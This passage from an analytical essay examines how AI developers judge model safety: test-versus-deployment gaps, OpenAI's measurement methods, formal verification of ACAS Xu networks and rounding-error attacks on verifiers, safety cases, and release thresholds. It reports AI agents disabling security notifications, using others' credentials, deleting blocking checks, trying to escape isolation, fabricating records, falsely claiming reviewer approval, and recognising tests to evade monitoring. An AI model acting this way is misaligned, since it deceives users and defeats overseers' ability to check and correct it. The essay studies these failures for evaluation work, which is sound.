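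to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put GPT-5.4's test result into it. With three models and two numbers to estimate, there was hardly any data to show whether a line was the right shape, and the simulation did better in most categories. The simulation needs no such line because it produces a rate directly. But deciding how far to trust that rate still depends on its record with earlier models.

Calibration avoids the circularity for the models that supplied the data. For the next model, it relies on the assumption that the relationship between test and deployment will stay much the same. This is a weaker requirement than knowing the answer in advance, and people can check the assumption after each release. However, they have to rely on it before the release, when it could be wrong.

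Even if the assumption holds, a few models give only a loose calibration. The six gaps that Hsu and Arnesen measured range from 10.2 to 37.4 points. If a seventh model comes from the same process, its gap is equally likely to hold any rank by size among the seven, so there is a 2 in 7 chance, or about 29%, that it will fall outside that range.

New models may not come from the same process, though. OpenAI says that each generation is better at recognising tests. If later models recognise more tests but still misjudge what the tests measure, the gap could widen. If they learn to guess this correctly, the gap could disappear, or even reverse so that tests make models look safer than they are. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, OpenAI accepts that the grounds for trusting one generation may not be enough for trusting a more capable one.

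In July 2026, OpenAI described how a new model built for long tasks had failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused the model's internal use, wrote new tests based on the failures, and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This is evidence that a test can predict behaviour in use well when its designers know what to look for, but here they learned that only from the first failures.

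### OpenAI's three ways of measuring alignment

OpenAI concedes at the start of its December account that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. The company therefore measures models in narrower settings, and says that a central research question is how well these measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations. It uses three kinds of measurement and acknowledges the limits of each.

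OpenAI writes fixed tests after identifying a failure, such as an agent exceeding its permissions or hiding an obstacle from the user, and repeats them on each new model to see whether the problem has returned. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that these tests cover only known risks in selected environments. They also become outdated, because an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI says it must keep making the tests more realistic and checking whether the results still apply in deployment.

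OpenAI also watches what models do during training and in use, where it can find problems that nobody had thought to test for. In one case, a user told an agent inside the company not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include automatic security notifications and switched them off. A fixed test would have caught this only if someone had anticipated the misunderstanding. But by watching models in use, the company learns of a failure only after it has happened. Deployment simulation is an attempt to get some of the same information earlier.

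The third method gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour in another model. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked them, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user. Like a red team's successful attacks, these findings do not show how often such failures happen in real work, and what the auditors find depends on their methods, access and resources.

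OpenAI argues that the three methods together are better evidence than any one alone. This is reasonable, because an auditor can find a failure that a replay is too small to include, and a replay can estimate how often a common failure occurs. But combining the methods adds little for a failure that is both rare in use and unknown to the auditors.

### Checks from outside the company

In both studies, OpenAI's researchers examined the company's own models, using records that outsiders cannot inspect and categories and graders that the researchers chose. OpenAI has an interest in results that suggest it can predict how its models behave and that they behave better in use than in tests. It did publish the failed prediction and the 21-fold error, which counts in the researchers' favour. But nobody else can check how they selected the moments from Codex logs, and the size of the gap depends on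 that selection.

Outsiders can repeat parts of the work with public data. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. They were compared only with ChatGPT's real rates of misbehaviour, so nobody yet knows whether WildChat would work as well for another company's models, or for agents.

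Researchers can also study deployment directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%, for instance by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved their work. These figures do not depend on a company's account of its own models. But Zhang did not pair them with test scores, so they cannot show whether a test would have predicted this behaviour, and the sessions may not be typical of how other people use agents.

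On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The assessors can receive access to training data, evaluation data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine, among other claims, the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

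## A mathematical proof about a neural network: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

Replaying old conversations can miss failures too rare to appear in the sample. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers have produced such proofs for small neural networks, and the best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, a system that guides drones away from other aircraft.

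### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that helps pilots avoid collisions. ACAS Xu is a newer system of this kind for unmanned aircraft. It takes sensor data about the drone and a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the drone can keep its course. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

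The developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table. It took up more than 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 neural networks to replace it, which together need less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and gives every advisory a score. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

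A network also gives answers for all the values between the table's entries, and nobody can check those one by one. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2 in a million on the failure rate, and that bound would apply only to encounters like the simulated ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to prove properties of the networks for whole regions of inputs.

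One property concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the drone. In that situation, the network must never answer "clear of conflict". In symbols, for every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

the scores must satisfy

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction to the intruder and ψ is its heading relative to the drone's (both in radians), and v_own and v_int are the speeds of the drone and the intruder in feet per second. The inequality means that at least one turn has a better score than "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they checked.

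The researchers checked ten properties, some of them on many networks, for a total of 171 checks. The property held in 130 checks, the program found an input that violated it in 36, and 5 checks ran out of time. One violation was a real fault, an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, and the researchers planned to fix it by retraining. The other 35 all concerned a single property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so these violations reflected a fault in the property rather than in the networks.

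### A proof by cases

The networks consist of simple units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A network with two of them is enough to show how a proof works. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

and suppose someone wants to prove that f(x) ≤ 1 whenever x is between 0 and 2. There are two cases:

- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then x − 1 is not positive, so the second ReLU gives 0. Then f(x) = x, which is at most 1.
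- If 1 < x ≤ 2, both ReLUs pass on their inputs. Then f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The cases cover every number in the range, so the proof is complete. A tester who tried a thousand values of x would have found no violation either, but would have had to assume that the values in between behave the same way.

The method works because each ReLU is either on or off, and within each combination of on and off ReLUs the whole network is a linear formula. A computer can then search each combination for an input that breaks the property by solving linear inequalities. If no combination contains such an input, the property holds.

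A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of "on" and "off" states, or about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues also proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of the combinations. While searching for a solution, it temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch later. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when repairs keep failing. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the resulting bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off. For the property about the oncoming intruder, it needed an average of about 1,240 splits per network.

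### What verifiers can handle now

Newer verifiers rely more on bounds. In the small example, x is never negative, so ReLU(x) = x. ReLU(x − 1) is never less than x − 1. Subtracting gives

f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1

which proves the property without any cases. The choice of bound matters. ReLU(x − 1) is also never less than 0, but using that instead would give only f(x) ≤ 2. The program α,β-CROWN carries straight-line bounds of this kind through a network layer by layer, adjusts them to make the final bound as tight as it can, and splits into cases where the bound is still too loose.

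It came first among 13 programs in the 2026 edition of an annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The test problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, but also much larger image classifiers such as VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights. A typical problem for an image classifier is to prove that its answer stays the same under every sufficiently small change to one picture. Proving this is much narrower than proving that the classifier recognises pictures correctly. A network may also be included in the contest even if no program can verify it within the time limit, which may be only a few minutes per problem.

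The organisers often do not know the right answer in advance. If two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that causes it, which the organisers can easily check by running that input through the network. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, so one false proof cancels 15 correct results. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants at the previous contest had to choose their programs' settings before the final problems became public, which made it harder to tailor a program to the test.

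These networks differ from a chatbot in more than size. The properties in the contest are mathematical conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. "Gives no useful help to a burglar" is not such a condition, and a faster verifier would not change that.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Verifiers typically treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

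Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to break properties that a verifier had declared proven. They tested small image classifiers, not ACAS Xu. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just confirm that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then found a permitted change that came very close to altering the answer and made tiny random adjustments to it, looking for one where rounding errors changed the answer. The method worked in 82 of 320 combinations of 64 pictures and five ways of running the network.

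For the same network and the same supposed proof, the attack's success rate depended on the software used to run the network. With one method of running it on a graphics chip, which is faster but produces larger rounding errors, the attack worked in 32 of 64 cases. With another method on the same chip, it worked in 8.

Jia and Rinard searched for borderline pictures, so 82 in 320 is not an estimate of how often a verified network fails in use. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a violation even for an unaltered picture from a test set.

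Someone who designs the network can exploit rounding more thoroughly. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit features of the computing environment, such as the order and precision of the arithmetic. The networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. They resemble the imaginary model with a component that recognises the test, except that the cue is in the rounding.

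A large enough margin solves the problem. Suppose a proof establishes that "clear of conflict" always scores at least k more than the best turn, and that rounding never changes a score by more than e. The computed scores then differ by at least

k − 2e

and the property survives if k is greater than 2e. But e has to be a proven limit for the particular software and chip. Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc safety margins guarantee nothing. Another remedy is to build networks with coarsely rounded numbers, so that the verifier and the deployed network get identical results.

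The ACAS Xu results have this weakness too, because Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and rebuilt the equations when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. In earlier years, the contest organisers accepted violations within a small tolerance to allow for rounding, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026 they stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. A counterexample whose outputs break the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence that a rival's proof is wrong.

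### From an advisory to a safe flight

Even with perfect arithmetic, the property about the oncoming intruder covers only one advisory at one moment. At the speeds in the property, the aircraft approach each other at at least about 1,940 feet per second, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone about 22 feet sideways. If they were already at the same height and on a direct collision course, the correct advisory would probably come too late.

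Avoiding a collision depends on the earlier advisories and on how the drone and the intruder move between them. Katz and colleagues left for future work whether following the networks' advice prevents collisions. Other researchers had already looked for safe regions in a table-based version of the system. A proof about a whole encounter has to follow the network through many advisories, each of which affects the next. The contest's standard language for writing properties could not express properties involving several uses of one network until a new version came out in 2026.

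Even on the inputs the property covers, a network could satisfy it and still give bad advice. A network that output "strong left" for every input would satisfy it, just as a chatbot that refused every request would pass a test of refusals. That network would fail another of the ten properties, which requires "strong right" when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. But Katz and colleagues checked that property on only one of the 45 networks.

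The proof also doesn't account for sensor errors, because it covers the numbers that reach the network, which may differ from the real positions of the aircraft. If an intruder is 1,790 feet away and the sensor reports 1,850, the input lies outside the proven range. Engineers can allow for this by proving the property for a wider range, such as 1,400 to 1,900 feet if the reported distance may be wrong by up to 100 feet. But the 100-foot figure has to come from testing the sensor in the weather and at the speeds it will encounter in use.

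### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, whose behavior people can learn only from experience. He concluded that no proof could guarantee how a program will perform.

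Fetzer mainly criticized the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written that deductive reasoning could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing a program. Ten researchers replied in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They said that Fetzer had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that anyone who accepted his reasoning would have to condemn most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that a proof can be conclusive about an abstract program or apply to a physical machine, but not both. He said that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it guarantees performance, but denied having called it useless.

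Others defended verification as a science. According to Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Bevier, Smith and Young replied that a physical logic gate matches its mathematical description so closely that the difference hardly matters. They argued that anyone who denies this must deny that mathematics can describe reality at all. Dobson and Randell took a middle position, accusing the field of overselling its work but holding that a proof is evidence because it rules out certain kinds of error.

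Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim that verifying a running program is strictly impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is true whatever happens, such as "the program will stop or it will not", a one-line proof establishes that the real program on the real machine meets it, though the proof gives no information about the program.

Barwise's own answer is more useful for a case like ACAS Xu. He grants that proofs apply to the world only as far as the mathematical model fits it, but points out that this is true of all applied mathematics and that models of computers are unusually good. Models of a computer's surroundings are much worse, and many faults in working software come from situations the designers did not foresee rather than from programming errors. Barwise therefore separates the correctness of a program from the correctness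 of the whole system, which includes its users and environment. The proof about the oncoming intruder concerns the program, so it does not establish that drones will not collide, which is a claim about the whole system.

Engineers who verify software still test it. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) asked a colleague what remains to be tested in seL4, an operating system core whose functions are fully verified. The list includes the assumptions behind the proof, seL4's speed, and whether its interface is what the designers intended. Paulson also argues that testing alone is a poor substitute for proof. A driver can predict how a car will handle a steep hill after a short drive, but software is more like a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A proof can rule out that kind of failure, but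 it can't show that the hardware will keep working as it has, which is Hume's problem of induction.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending the proof to cover the system's environment. In a guaranteed safe system, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its environment, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how both aircraft can move and how wrong the sensors can be. The specification might require the aircraft to stay 500 feet apart throughout an encounter.

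Such a proof would cover much more than a single advisory. The remaining doubt is whether the world model is right. Let p be the proven limit on the probability of a violation when the world model holds, and m the probability that something happens which the model does not cover. Then

probability of a violation ≤ p + m

Suppose p is one in a billion, and engineers have compared the model with 3,000 recorded encounters and found that it covers all of them. By the rule of three, m could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is a million times larger than p. A stricter proof would not reduce m. Engineers can reduce it by making the model more conservative, for instance by letting the simulated intruder turn faster than any known aircraft. However, if the intruder can turn fast enough, no advisory is safe, so the system cannot be proved safe.

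Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that world models good enough for strong guarantees are mostly out of reach, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress. He favours using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for other safety work.

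The proposal's defenders reply that the world model need not be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires only as much detail as the specification and the use demand. In the discussion under Dickson's post, one defender adds that critics are wrong to ask whether people can verify arbitrary software, because engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automatic method turned what it had learned into ordinary program code, and researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but he thinks the approach is promising enough to ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits, just as the law already bans medicines without them.

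These replies are convincing for systems whose task has a short, exact description. Addition has one, and the movement of two aircraft nearly does. The replies are much weaker for a general assistant that gives advice on biology, where the harm depends on what people do with the answer and on how organisms behave. Another participant in the discussion, a strong supporter of software that carries its own proofs, still found the proposals that Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic". Better automated proof would reduce the verifier's work, but would not supply the missing science of how people and organisms behave.

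Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that the limits are fundamental as well as practical. One argument is that having a system check the meaning of its own behaviour is NP-complete even in simplified forms. That result alone is not very discouraging, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and Katz and colleagues still verified the oncoming-intruder property for 42 of them. Writing the specification and the world model is the more serious obstacle.

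### Proofs in pure mathematics

Pure mathematics has no environment to model. The claim that f(x) ≤ 1 for every x between 0 and 2 is about numbers, and the proof by cases covers every such x. Mathematicians can also write a proof in a formal language and have a program check each step. The checker runs on a physical computer, so Fetzer's argument applies to anyone's confidence in the check, but not to the theorem, which isn't about physical devices. Other people can also repeat the check with different software.

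The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant. Barwise observes that errors often arise when people translate a description from English into formal notation. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0 unless the user chooses a number type that includes negatives. Someone could therefore write a valid proof that x − y is never negative for natural numbers x and y, but the theorem would not be about ordinary subtraction.

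The same mistake is possible with ACAS Xu. The heading ψ can never exceed π (about 3.14), and the property about the oncoming intruder applies when ψ is at least 3.10. If someone had typed 3.20 instead, no input would meet the conditions, and a verifier would confirm the property for any network. A positive control, such as a network that always answers "clear of conflict", would reveal the error because it would pass when it should fail.

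## Deciding on evidence that cannot settle the matter: thresholds, safety cases and the burden of proof

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot or a programming agent is safe, because "safe" has no definition precise enough for a verifier to check. Companies still have to decide whether to release a model, add safeguards or hold it back, and any of these choices can be a mistake. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to make this decision while unsure how dangerous a model was.

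### Three decisions made in doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stricter than those it had used before. They included classifiers that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. In Anthropic's own trial, people planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for earlier models but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require it. Its policy required the stricter safeguards unless it could show that a model did not need them, so the burden of proof lay on the claim of safety.

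Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without ASL-3, because it judged that model to be below the threshold. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objects that Anthropic did not explain how it reached this judgement. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

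On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's rules for severe risks, this is roughly the ability to break into many well-defended systems without human help. The evidence was preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), but OpenAI acted on it at once. It applied its strictest controls to Astra and began monitoring all of the model's tool use, which added about 20% to the computing that tool use required. Many training and testing jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems, so the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to continue. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical.

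Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users in tests than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also more readily acted without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI inferred that it would also be a worse product. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business.

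This inference needed less evidence than the other two. OpenAI only had to judge whether GPT-6.1 Astra would deceive people in real work more often than GPT-6 Astra, not how often it would do so. The comparison could still mislead if the two models had interpreted the tests differently. But customers already had the older model, so holding back the new one by mistake would have done them little harm.

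### Inductive risk

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), by the philosopher Richard Rudner, argues that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison requires far more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

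By this argument, the same test record could justify letting a model recommend films and fail to justify letting it run a power station.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do, rather than accept or reject it themselves. In one of his examples, a batch of polio vaccine might contain live virus. The probability that it was safe could be high enough to give it to animals but too low to give it to children, so no single standard for accepting "this batch is safe" would suit both uses. Rudner had argued that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey disagreed, because being fairly confident of something is different from accepting a statement about one's confidence.

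Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, pointed out that scientists take risks of this kind long before they report a result. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours risks a false alarm, and leaving them out risks missing a danger. METR had to make a similar choice in scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and any probability calculated from the resulting time horizon would have depended on it. Douglas does not think that values can replace evidence. Wanting a model to be safe is no reason to believe that it is, although the consequences of a mistake may affect how much evidence someone should demand.

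Evaluators can follow much of Jeffrey's advice even if Douglas is right. METR, for example, published its estimate under all three scoring methods so readers could see how much the result depended on the method. But a company deciding whether to release a model has to act on the probability as well as report it.

### A threshold for the evidence

The link between costs and evidence can be made exact. Suppose a company has only two options, to release a model or hold it back, and define:

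- O: the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe rather than safe
- R: the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe
- L: the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of holding back a safe one

After the test, the odds that the model is unsafe are O × R. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

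P(unsafe) × L < P(safe) × 1

Dividing both sides by P(safe) and by L shows that the odds after the test must be below 1/L. So the company should release the model only if

R < 1/(L × O)

If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one, and the odds before the test are even, R must be below 0.01 before release is justified. The result must be more than 100 times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one, which brings the probability that the model is unsafe below 1%. With Kaur's more favourable rates, one failed red-team campaign gives an R of 1/9. Two independent failed campaigns give 1/81, which is still too high, and three give 1/729, which is low enough.

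The formula also shows where the burden of proof falls. If there is no evidence, R is 1, and the company should hold the model back unless the prior odds of danger are below 1/L. With the same L, a company that thinks its model is almost certainly harmless can default to releasing it. Many disputes about the burden of proof are therefore partly disputes about the prior odds, which the test does not supply.

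L may also differ between the company and the public, because the company bears much of the loss from a delay, while other people may bear most of the harm from an unsafe model. Suppose L is 5 for the company and 100 for the public, and the prior odds are even. Evidence with an R of 0.1 would then meet the company's threshold of 0.2 but be ten times too weak to meet the public's threshold of 0.01.

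In practice a company can also release a model with extra safeguards. Suppose holding back a safe model causes a loss of 1, and releasing a dangerous one without safeguards causes a loss of 100. The safeguards add a loss of 0.1 and prevent 90% of the harm. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous.

| Option | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Release without extra safeguards | 100p | Below about 0.1% |
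| Release with safeguards | 0.1 + 10p | Between about 0.1% and 8% |
| Hold back | 1 − p | Above about 8% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a company can reasonably treat a model as dangerous when it thinks the model probably isn't. The phrase "cannot rule out" fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 60%, yet with these figures the company should add safeguards at 1% and hold the model back at 60%. Taken literally, the phrase applies to every model, because no test can rule out a dangerous ability. A company that uses it should give at least a rough probability, as Jeffrey's argument implies.

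### A safety case for one claim

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used safety cases in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough, by which it means that the systems do not pose an unacceptable risk.

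For example, a company might claim that releasing a model in its chat service will not substantially help untrained people to make a dangerous virus. Its safety case could include these three arguments:

| Argument | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot get the model to give such help | Skilled attackers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak | Real attackers are no more skilled or persistent; the service has the same safeguards as the tested system |
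| Novices could not use the help if they got it | Novices with a model did little better in a laboratory trial | The new model gives no better laboratory advice than the one in the trial |
| The company would soon stop a jailbreak that spread | Staff found and closed planted weaknesses within a day | Real jailbreaks are as easy to notice; attackers need more than a day |

This layout lets a reader challenge each argument separately. Someone who thinks models have improved since the trial can give little weight to the second row and ask whether the first and third are enough without it. A list of benchmark scores would not show which results the conclusion depends on. However, the assumptions may still be false, and a company may leave out the one that matters most.

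### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A model can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour.

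The documentation would cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. In the review process described in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the writers of the safety case would look for weaknesses in it and submit a dissenting report, to which the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermined the case, OpenAI would pause all the affected runs. A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded in time to a high-priority alert.

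These rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, since disagreement or silence stops the run. But the writers, the critic and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI and may share its view of the downsides. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring that auditors have enough access to check the case.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before its release to customers.

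In December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability limit. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without passing a limit based on perplexity alone.

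### Lines of argument that share an assumption

Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers what would happen to its safety arguments if models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company. It also intends to keep parallel arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models during deployment.

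Several lines of argument help because one can hold when another fails. But Anthropic also said that models may understand its monitoring better than researchers think, which would reduce confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in it. A model could therefore use the same ability to defeat both the tests and the monitoring.

Suppose a company has n lines of evidence, each of which would miss an unsafe model with probability q. If they are independent, all of them miss it with probability qⁿ. Now suppose they share an assumption, for example that the model does not understand its oversight well enough to evade it. Let s be the probability that this assumption is false for an unsafe model, and suppose that every line then fails. The probability that all of them miss the model becomes

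s + (1 − s)qⁿ

With three lines and q at 0.1, the probability is 0.1% if the lines are independent. If s is 5%, it rises to about 5.1%. If a safe model would always pass, these are also the values of R. The first is well below the threshold of 0.01 for L = 100 and even odds, and the second is about five times the threshold. Adding more lines that share the assumption cannot bring the figure below 5%. The company would gain more by testing the assumption or by adding a line of argument that doesn't need it.

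OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. Some of these layers share an assumption, because tests and monitoring both work better when a model writes down what it intends to do. Cutting the training system off from the internet, which OpenAI now considers the responsible approach, works regardless of what the model writes, as long as the barriers have no holes. OpenAI checks for holes by having its strongest models try to get out, but if those models held back, this layer too would depend on models behaving honestly in a test.

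### Conclusions that companies do not explain

Stein-Perlman's 2025 review of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic found that the companies often published test results without explaining why the results supported their conclusions. OpenAI ran four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting on o3. The model scored close to the maximum on the first and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for high risk, though close to reaching it. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Neither company said what result would have changed its conclusion.

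Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. Meta cited low scores on some cybersecurity tests as evidence that a model lacked dangerous abilities, but other researchers raised the score on one set of tests from 5% to 100% with a better set-up. According to Stein-Perlman, the model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown this. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research tasks rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts.

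Companies can defend their conclusions by arguing that written tests exaggerate what a model can help people do. One reader of Stein-Perlman's article defended Anthropic's high thresholds this way, pointing out that tests do not require long-term memory or learning on the job. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices gained little from models that did well on virology questions, gives this argument some support. But it is a linking assumption, and a company that relies on it should state it and give the evidence.

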